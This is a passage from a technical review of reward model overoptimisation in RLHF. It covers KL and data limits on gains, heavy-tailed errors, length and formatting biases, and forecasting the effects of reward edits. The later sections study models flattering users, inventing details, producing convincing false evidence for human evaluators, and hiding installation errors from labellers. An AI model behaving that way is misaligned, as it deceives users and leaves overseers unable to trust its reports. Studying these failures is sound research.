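Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If developers have M comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

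σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The gain therefore cannot exceed a limit set by the KL divergence or a limit set by the data, whichever is lower.

**The limit from the KL divergence.** For any reward, a policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence cannot exceed β · log Z, the value at the exact optimum. (Here β is the KL coefficient again.) Z is the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy. For normally distributed rewards with a mean of zero, log Z is σ²/(2β²). A policy that uses K nats can therefore gain at most

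βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, so the tightest limit comes from the β that makes the sum smallest, σ/√(2K). Substituting it gives σ√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response that was never compared gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt, and no policy can do better than always choosing the best of these.

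It remains to find how good the best of N normal draws can be. For any positive number t, exp(t × highest) is no larger than the sum of exp(t × draw) over all N draws, which has an average of N · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of the highest draw is at most

log N / t + tσ²/2

This is smallest at t = √(2 log N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log N). Setting N = 2pM + 1, where the added 1 counts the option of gaining nothing, gives the limit.

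With p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the data can support a KL divergence of about 5.3 nats and a gain of up to 3.3 standard deviations. With 100,000 comparisons, the figures are 7.6 nats and 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times the data therefore supports about 2.3 more nats but raises the maximum gain by only a fifth.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the limit. They compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses to rank the whole set, then choose the highest-ranked relevant response. This achieves the predicted growth, up to a constant factor, even when the labels contain random noise.

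The theorem explains why quality first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and why it reaches a ceiling, but not why it then declines. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of true reward given the labels, so optimising it further does no harm. Quality declines only if the reward model makes worse use of its data. Developers cannot measure p directly, so the theorem can suggest how much to increase the KL divergence when they collect more comparisons, but not what KL divergence to start from.

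A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, which grows with the square root of log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, a curve in the square root of M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. When the researchers added realistic noise to the labels, the log M curve fitted slightly better than the predicted curve. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the predicted curve fitted significantly better than all the others. The results strongly support the claim that returns on more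 comparisons diminish very fast, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula, since each fit used only ten reward models.

The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts.

Aouad and colleagues tested the result with best-of-n and with a second method that reweighted the same sampled responses by exp(score/β), as the formula for the optimal policy does. They left policy training and human preferences to future work. Reinforcement learning can generate responses that would never appear among 8,192 samples from the reference policy, so the peak could come at a different point in a policy trained that way.

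### When a limit on KL divergence protects

Whether a limit on KL divergence prevents overoptimisation depends partly on how common very large errors are in the reward model's scores. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an extremely high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet be no better than the reference policy.

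Suppose the probability that a score exceeds x is 1/x³. A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such responses once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1.5 points while diverging from the original policy by only 0.013 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million once in a million times, the average rises by the same 1.5 points with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. With sufficiently extreme scores, a policy can achieve any gain in average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the extreme scores are all errors, almost every response is as good as before, and the rest are worse than their scores indicate.

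This cannot happen when the tails are lighter. If the probability of a score above x falls as e^(−x), producing scores above 1,000 in one response out of 1,000 raises the average by about 1 point and adds about 1 nat of KL divergence. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change adds about 500 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the KL coefficient shrinks towards zero. Tails also matter when optimisation means keeping only the responses that score above a threshold. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, this yields no gain in quality once the threshold is high enough. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that in earlier general results, too, the outcome depends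 on whether quality or error has the heavier tail.

The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, and possibly quality. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, since the policy could then make its few extreme responses increasingly extreme. To prevent this, developers could bound the reward or measure the distance from the reference policy differently. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence, which weights large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does, rules out unlimited gains in proxy reward for a certain class of tails.

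To test whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were close to normally distributed. Scores of random token sequences also looked light-tailed for a smaller reward model, but were ambiguous for Starling. The researchers then searched automatically for sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised its average score by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

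These tests covered two reward models and a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they could easily have missed rare extremes. But if errors are usually light-tailed, something else must explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality. Optimising for errors may bring out features that people dislike, so the responses with the most inflated scores would also be poor.

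Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but for responses within one standard deviation of the mean, it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those that score above 3 have an average of only 0.34. A truly excellent response is so rare that most scores above 3 belong to ordinary responses with lucky errors. (The paper states that average quality goes to zero as the threshold rises further. It actually climbs back towards 1, but goes no higher.)

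In some training runs, quality has fallen even at a low KL divergence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was below 0.01, but GRPO code often logs KL divergence per token. If this run did so, the figure for a whole answer would be much larger. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers changed from right to wrong between the start and end of training, and only 4 changed from wrong to right.

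A given KL divergence does not indicate the same degree of overoptimisation in every policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes with a bonus for varied responses in place of the KL penalty. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised, while the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters had not collapsed. A KL limit that was safe in one training run may therefore not be safe in the next.

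### What low error on the training data can guarantee

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a LessWrong forum summary of their conference paper, examine whether making the reward model accurate enough is guaranteed to prevent this problem. They measure a policy by its regret, which runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They call a distribution of training data safe if, for every reward model with a low enough average error on it, any policy that is optimal according to that model has low regret.

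If the training data cover every possible response, a low enough error guarantees this. But the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. Language models can produce so many responses that most have a tiny probability, and no realistic amount of training would get the error that low.

For a fixed level of error, many training data distributions are unsafe, meaning that a reward model can stay within that error and still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose a bad policy gives only responses that together make up less than 1% of the training data. A reward model could give these responses the highest possible score and score all others correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error would be below 0.01, yet the bad policy would be optimal under that reward model.

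Choosing different training data may not help. If 100 bad policies have no responses in common, then in any dataset, the responses of at least one of them must make up no more than 1% of the data. Fluri and colleagues think that language models meet this condition, because a harmful answer can be written in so many styles. In one of their examples, the model answers a dangerous question and replaces every space in its answer with a cat emoji. Such answers would rarely appear in the comparisons, so a reward model could overrate them without noticeably raising its error.

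A KL penalty makes this harder but does not prevent it, because a high enough score can outweigh a tiny reference probability. With β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a billion makes up half of the optimal policy's output if it scores about 2.1 points above all the others. If that score is a mistake, it adds only about two billionths of a point to the average error under the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this for RLHF. If every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, comparisons sampled from that policy are unsafe by their definition.

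This is a worst-case analysis, in which a single badly wrong reward model makes the data unsafe, however unlikely developers are to end up with it. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, as it does elsewhere, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice come from this cause. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose before it fell, and larger proxy reward models delayed the fall predictably, which suggests that the errors of typical reward models are much milder than the theory allows. But those experiments measured averages, and a harmful but very rare response would barely change an average.

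## Length, formatting and other features that reward models overvalue

The errors that researchers find most often in real reward models are higher scores for responses that are longer, contain more lists or use more technical terms, even when readers do not benefit.

Reward models overvalue length because of the comparisons they are trained on. Thorough answers are usually long, so length predicts the labellers' choices even if they care only about thoroughness. Any feature that improves the reward model's predictions lowers its training loss, and length is much easier to detect than thoroughness. The policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no more thorough.

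### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations, each with two replies by a language model that was told to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other.

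| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
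| Win rate over the supervised model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length, the researchers grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the reward within groups hardly rose. The 2% figure is unreliable because the lengths before and after training overlapped little, but a run with a KL penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together and still gave only 15%. Stack's responses started near the length limit, so they had less room to grow.

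A slight preference for longer responses in the data can lead to a strong correlation between length and reward if the reward model learns little else. If length were the only feature it used, a 55.7% preference for the longer response would correspond to a score difference of 0.23, yet length would account for all the variation in scores. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices, so it had probably learned little besides length. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. With the study's KL coefficient of 0.04, a score difference of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by about 300 at the exact optimum.

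Singhal and colleagues also tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each training pair. Most differences stayed close to zero, which means the model learned little from most of the data. The large differences mostly favoured the longer response, even when the labels favoured the shorter one. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT this lowered accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation between reward and length remained at 0.62, so longer responses winning more often in the training data cannot fully explain it.

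For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a set length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained with a learned reward model. The judges were language models simulating humans, and they may favour long responses, but that bias does not explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the supervised model were longer than those from the policy trained on the length formula (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of the time. Without the KL penalty, the length formula's win rate fell to 53%. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

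### Lists, bold text and jargon

Formatting is easier to study than length because researchers can remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took 200 responses with each kind of formatting, removed only that formatting and asked several judges to compare the two versions. A judge indifferent to formatting would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75%. An open reward model chose the version with bold text 95.5% of the time but the version with emojis only 15%.

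A small amount of data can bias a reward model toward lists. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without any lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the other was the same response without it. The reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%. The added pairs probably had such a large effect because their two responses differed only in the list, so the reward model could fit the labels only by giving lists a higher score.

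Removing every example of a feature from the training data does not reliably fix the problem either. A reward model trained on data without bold text still favored it 57.5% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on that model's scores with DPO used bold text and lists more often than before, although it had already used them heavily.

A reward model's preference for a feature is an error only if people do not share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' choices with people's on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five features. A language model rewrote each response to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions showed traces of rewriting. Reward models and people both usually chose the version with a list, and disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs. Reward models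 disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time on jargon and on vague, general claims.

The preferences in the reward models' training data were milder. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, responses with a list were preferred 65.5% of the time over responses without one, and responses with jargon were preferred 54.4% of the time over responses without it. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's. The figures for single features are rough, because people judged only 100 pairs per feature, with three people judging each pair.

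### The price of a feature

Tests like these count how often a judge chooses the version with the feature, but not how much the feature adds to the score. Wang and colleagues, in the forecasting study that also tested how far a policy moves toward its optimum, call this amount the feature's price:

price = E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y without the feature) ]

The table shows the average fall in proxy and gold reward, in standard deviations, when a feature is deleted and every other character stays the same. The proxy reward came from a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, and the gold reward was the average of two larger ones. Both were measured on 18,537 responses from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

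| Deleted | Fall in proxy reward | Fall in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| List markers | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The proxy overvalues formatting as a whole by 0.27 standard deviations but undervalues headers and bold text when the list markers stay. The value it places on a feature therefore depends on what else is in the response. Deleting headers, bold text and list markers together lowers the proxy reward more than twice as much as the separate deletions would imply. The method may explain part of this difference, because deleting them all together also merged the lists into paragraphs.

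Length has no price in this sense, since nobody can shorten a response and keep everything else.

### Why the policy follows the covariance

A policy does not add and delete features one at a time. It makes whole responses more or less likely, with everything they contain. Consider one small update that multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηA), where A is its advantage and η is the size of the step. For small steps, exp(ηA) is close to 1 + ηA, so the average amount of a feature f changes by about

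η · E[ f · A ] = η · Cov(f, r)

The two sides are equal because the advantage is the score minus its average for the prompt. The covariance is within-prompt, so it is positive if responses with more of the feature than usual for that prompt also score higher than usual.

For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of four responses to a prompt. The reward model adds 0.5 for every header and nothing for length.

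| Response | Words | Headers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 400 | 2 | 1 |

Adding words to any of these responses would not raise its score. But the longer responses have more headers, so the covariance between length and score is 37.5. With η = 0.1, one update raises the average length by about 3.75 words. If every response had exactly one header, the average length would not change, however much each header added to the score.

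Someone who knew that each header adds 0.5 to the score could have predicted this growth by multiplying 0.5 by the covariance between headers and length, which is 75, to get 37.5. But this calculation works only if it includes every feature that affects the score. Suppose response 4 also contains a worked example, which raises its score from 1 to 2, and nobody has measured how much worked examples add. The covariance between length and score doubles to 75, and the length grows twice as fast, but the prediction remains 37.5.

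The same reasoning applies when developers replace or edit a reward model. They can sample responses from the current policy, score them with the old and new models, and calculate the covariance between each feature and the change in score, without needing to know why the scores changed.

### Equal accuracy, different habits

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built the testbed that the forecasting study later used. They trained policies against two equally accurate reward models, and the policies developed almost opposite habits.

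One reward model started from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Both learned from the same pool of comparisons, which the gold reward had labelled. The Qwen model learned faster, so the researchers gave it only 3,000 pairs, and both then predicted 79.8% of held-out choices. A Qwen policy and a Llama policy each trained against both reward models, with three runs of 600 steps for each of the four combinations. The gold reward levelled off during training and hardly fell, but between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in gold reward. (The researchers call this unbacked part rent.)

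The researchers then asked the policies 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about things that do not exist, such as the provisions of an invented law on seeds. In an honest reply to the second kind, the policy would say that it cannot verify the item.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
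|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Both policies answered nearly every question when trained against the Qwen reward model, inventing any details they lacked. When trained against the Llama reward model, they mostly stopped answering and explained how to look the answer up. The Llama reward model changed their behavior much more, because both policies already invented details in most cases before training. Neither reward model much changed how often the policies adopted a user's wrong suggestion.

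Before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, although their gold reward was 0.80 to 1.12 lower. This is consistent with the habit the policies developed. The Llama reward model's scores match the results of training less closely. It scored the two kinds of answer equally when the Qwen policy wrote them, but it scored the Llama policy's inventions up to 0.56 higher, and training still reduced that policy's inventions from 95% to 30%. These figures compare answers to different questions and leave out the deflecting answers that eventually prevailed. A within-prompt covariance would have included those answers if the policy had produced any.

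The two reward models also led to different amounts of formatting. Wang and colleagues deleted one feature at a time from the final responses and measured how much of the unbacked reward disappeared. Formatting accounted for 35% when a Qwen policy was trained against the Qwen reward model, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model, where lists of external resources accounted for about 5%. A separate estimate linked 14% to 30% of the unbacked reward to length. The share was highest for the Qwen policy trained against the Llama reward model, and that policy's responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens. The length estimate is a correlation, and it overlaps with the estimate for formatting. Together, the measured features accounted for no more than half of the unbacked reward.

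These policies are small, but formatting also increases in larger public models. In Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, the share of responses with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during DPO. It hardly changed in the next stage, which used rewards that a program could check.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

If the policy follows the covariance, developers should be able to forecast how a new reward model will change the policy. To test this, Wang and colleagues changed the reward for four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources.

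They retrained the proxy on its original pairs plus about 2,400 pairs in which one response had a feature and the other was the same response without it. The labels were probabilities instead of choices. If the original proxy scored the response with headers 1 point higher, a control model learned to prefer it with probability σ(1), or 73%, so its reward for headers stayed the same. To raise that reward by 4 points, they added 4 to the difference and used σ(5), or 99.3%, as the label. Eight edited models combined higher and lower rewards for the four features in different ways.

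The researchers used the control and each of the eight edited reward models to train six starting policies for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. Before the runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy and recorded their forecasts. All six policies were the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with different random seeds, so the runs can show whether a result is repeatable, but not whether it holds for larger models.

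Two of the edited models made responses so long that 30% and 48% of them reached the length limit. The researchers excluded these two models under a rule fixed in advance. That left 24 changes to forecast, one for each combination of edited model and feature. In 20 of them, the forecast had the same direction for all six policies, and that direction was always right. The forecast from prices also got all 20 directions right, so the two methods differed only in how well they predicted the size of the changes. The table shows the explained share, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and 0% for a forecast of no change.

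| Feature | Forecast from covariance | Forecast from prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

Forecasts based on the reward given directly for each feature did better than the covariance forecast for headers but much worse for length, which received no direct reward. When a reward model gave more reward for headers, the longer responses that contained them gained more than the headers alone could explain. Leaving out the two runaway edits did not help the covariance forecast. With them included, it explained 83% of the variation, compared with 15% for the forecast based on direct rewards.

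The 82% is only partly an advance prediction, because the covariance gives the relative sizes of the changes and the researchers fitted one multiplier for each feature after the runs. For a harder test, they kept these multipliers fixed and replaced the proxy with three reward models trained on more data. The forecast got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66% of the response. It also worked with GRPO after the researchers adjusted for how that algorithm rescales rewards.

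With all three better reward models, the policy's responses became longer and contained more formatting, while the gold reward rose. More formatting alone therefore does not show that a policy's reward model has become worse.

### Forecasting harm

Developers usually care more about whether an edit improves the policy than about the number of headers. The same calculation can forecast this if it uses the unbacked reward (the proxy reward minus the gold reward) in place of the feature. This requires a gold reward for the sampled responses but no list of features.

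Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits by harm almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits it had ranked least harmful were mostly the worst. No edit changed the unbacked reward by more than 0.03 standard deviations at first, but the largest later change was 0.23. A short trial run would have misled developers just as badly, because the actual ranking reversed between the two periods. The same reversal occurred with GRPO.

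This did not happen with the three real upgrades. The forecast ranked them correctly, and their order was the same at step 200. The forecast also correctly predicted that every upgrade would lower the unbacked reward and raise the gold reward for all six starting policies. This is stronger evidence than the ranking, since three items would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

Wang and colleagues later looked for the cause of the reversal. The edits that did the most harm late in training had generally moved the policy furthest from its starting point. The two that moved it furthest had lowered the score for headers, which none of the real upgrades did. But in 27 follow-up runs with equal rises and cuts in formatting scores, the gold reward did not consistently fall as the distance grew, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. They advise developers to track the KL divergence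 during training and to repeat the forecast on fresh samples at a later checkpoint, because the covariance changes as the policy moves.

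## When the comparisons do not record what users want

Even a reward model that predicts every label correctly can train a policy that fails users, if the labels are a poor record of what users want. Labellers may approve of answers because the answers are pleasing or convincing, or they may be unable to see what matters. Users may also want different things from one another, which a single score cannot express.

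### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user responded to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

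To find out whether comparisons encourage this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the labellers' choices from these features. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Being more truthful also made a response more likely to be chosen.

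Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This was a hard test, because the researchers had used a related reward model to pick each persuasive response from 4,096 samples. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

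Training on these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds measured. Two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the policy was already sycophantic when that stage began, so some of its sycophancy came from earlier training.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often people preferred the response that agreed more with the user in three datasets. Anthropic's labels came from crowd workers, Chatbot Arena's from its visitors, and Community Alignment's from people in five countries.

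| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement even more when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labellers, any of which could have caused the difference.

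As with length, training can magnify a weak preference. In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable response won 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. If a reward model learned a general preference of that strength, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by about 35. The harm depends on whether the reward model learns to favour agreement only when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it could learn to favour agreement in general from data full of valid claims, but they did not test this by training a policy on these datasets' labels.

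### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the reward changed. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

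Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal is added with weight w, the honest reply's total score is higher by 0.5 − w. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy gives the honest reply 88% of the time at w = 0.3, but 12% of the time at w = 0.7.

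Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that such a switch can be abrupt. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, a tiny change in the reward can move the optimal policy entirely from one to the other. Adding a reward for varied responses makes the change gradual. OpenAI's description fits this theory, but the company called its account an early assessment and did not report a training run without the thumbs signal, so the two accounts do not show how much that signal contributed.

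OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but the trial's measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

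By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when user trials went well. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The thumbs ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time, but users can like a reply that would leave them worse off if they followed it.

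### Convincing wrong answers

Labellers can also approve a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In a programming task, another policy of the same size wrote code.

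The researchers trained the reading policy with PPO against two reward models, one trained on human judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming policy received a reward if its code passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

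| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. On reading questions, the trained policies produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Faulty programs became harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

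Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and cast doubt on how far they apply to ordinary RLHF. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, and that the policy received only the beginning of it. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not check its answers, so the policy could earn more reward almost only by sounding convincing.

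Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from including the passage.

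They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but they show what can happen when the reward depends on an argument without the facts needed to check it.

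### Actions that labellers cannot see

When an assistant searches the web or runs commands, labellers sometimes see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software. If the installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or hide it. A labeller who sees a log without errors has to guess whether the installation worked.

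Suppose that a successful installation is worth 1 to the user and a visible failure 0. A hidden failure is worth −0.2, because the user discovers it later. The labeller believes that a short log without errors means success 90% of the time, so such a log seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.88. The agent can also print a long log that proves success but costs the user 0.05 in reading time. (These numbers are invented.)

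| What happened | True value | Value to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, error shown | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, error hidden | −0.2 | 0.88 |
| Success, short log | 1 | 0.88 |
| Success, long log | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A reward model that perfectly fits this labeller's choices learns the right-hand column. When an installation fails, the policy earns more reward by hiding the error. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes labellers overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would. The definition does not require intent to deceive. When an installation succeeds, the policy earns more reward by printing the long log, although the short one would serve the user better. This is overjustification, in which the policy gives up some real value to make a better impression.

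Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the labeller, then any policy that is optimal by the labeller's beliefs but not by the true values must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. As with other errors that labellers share, collecting more labels would not help.

A labeller would judge each policy correctly on average if they knew exactly how it behaved and reasoned perfectly. If half of all installations fail, a policy that hides its failures is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4 per attempt, and one that shows them is worth 0.5. But real labellers do not know the policy that well, and their beliefs about it become outdated as training changes it.

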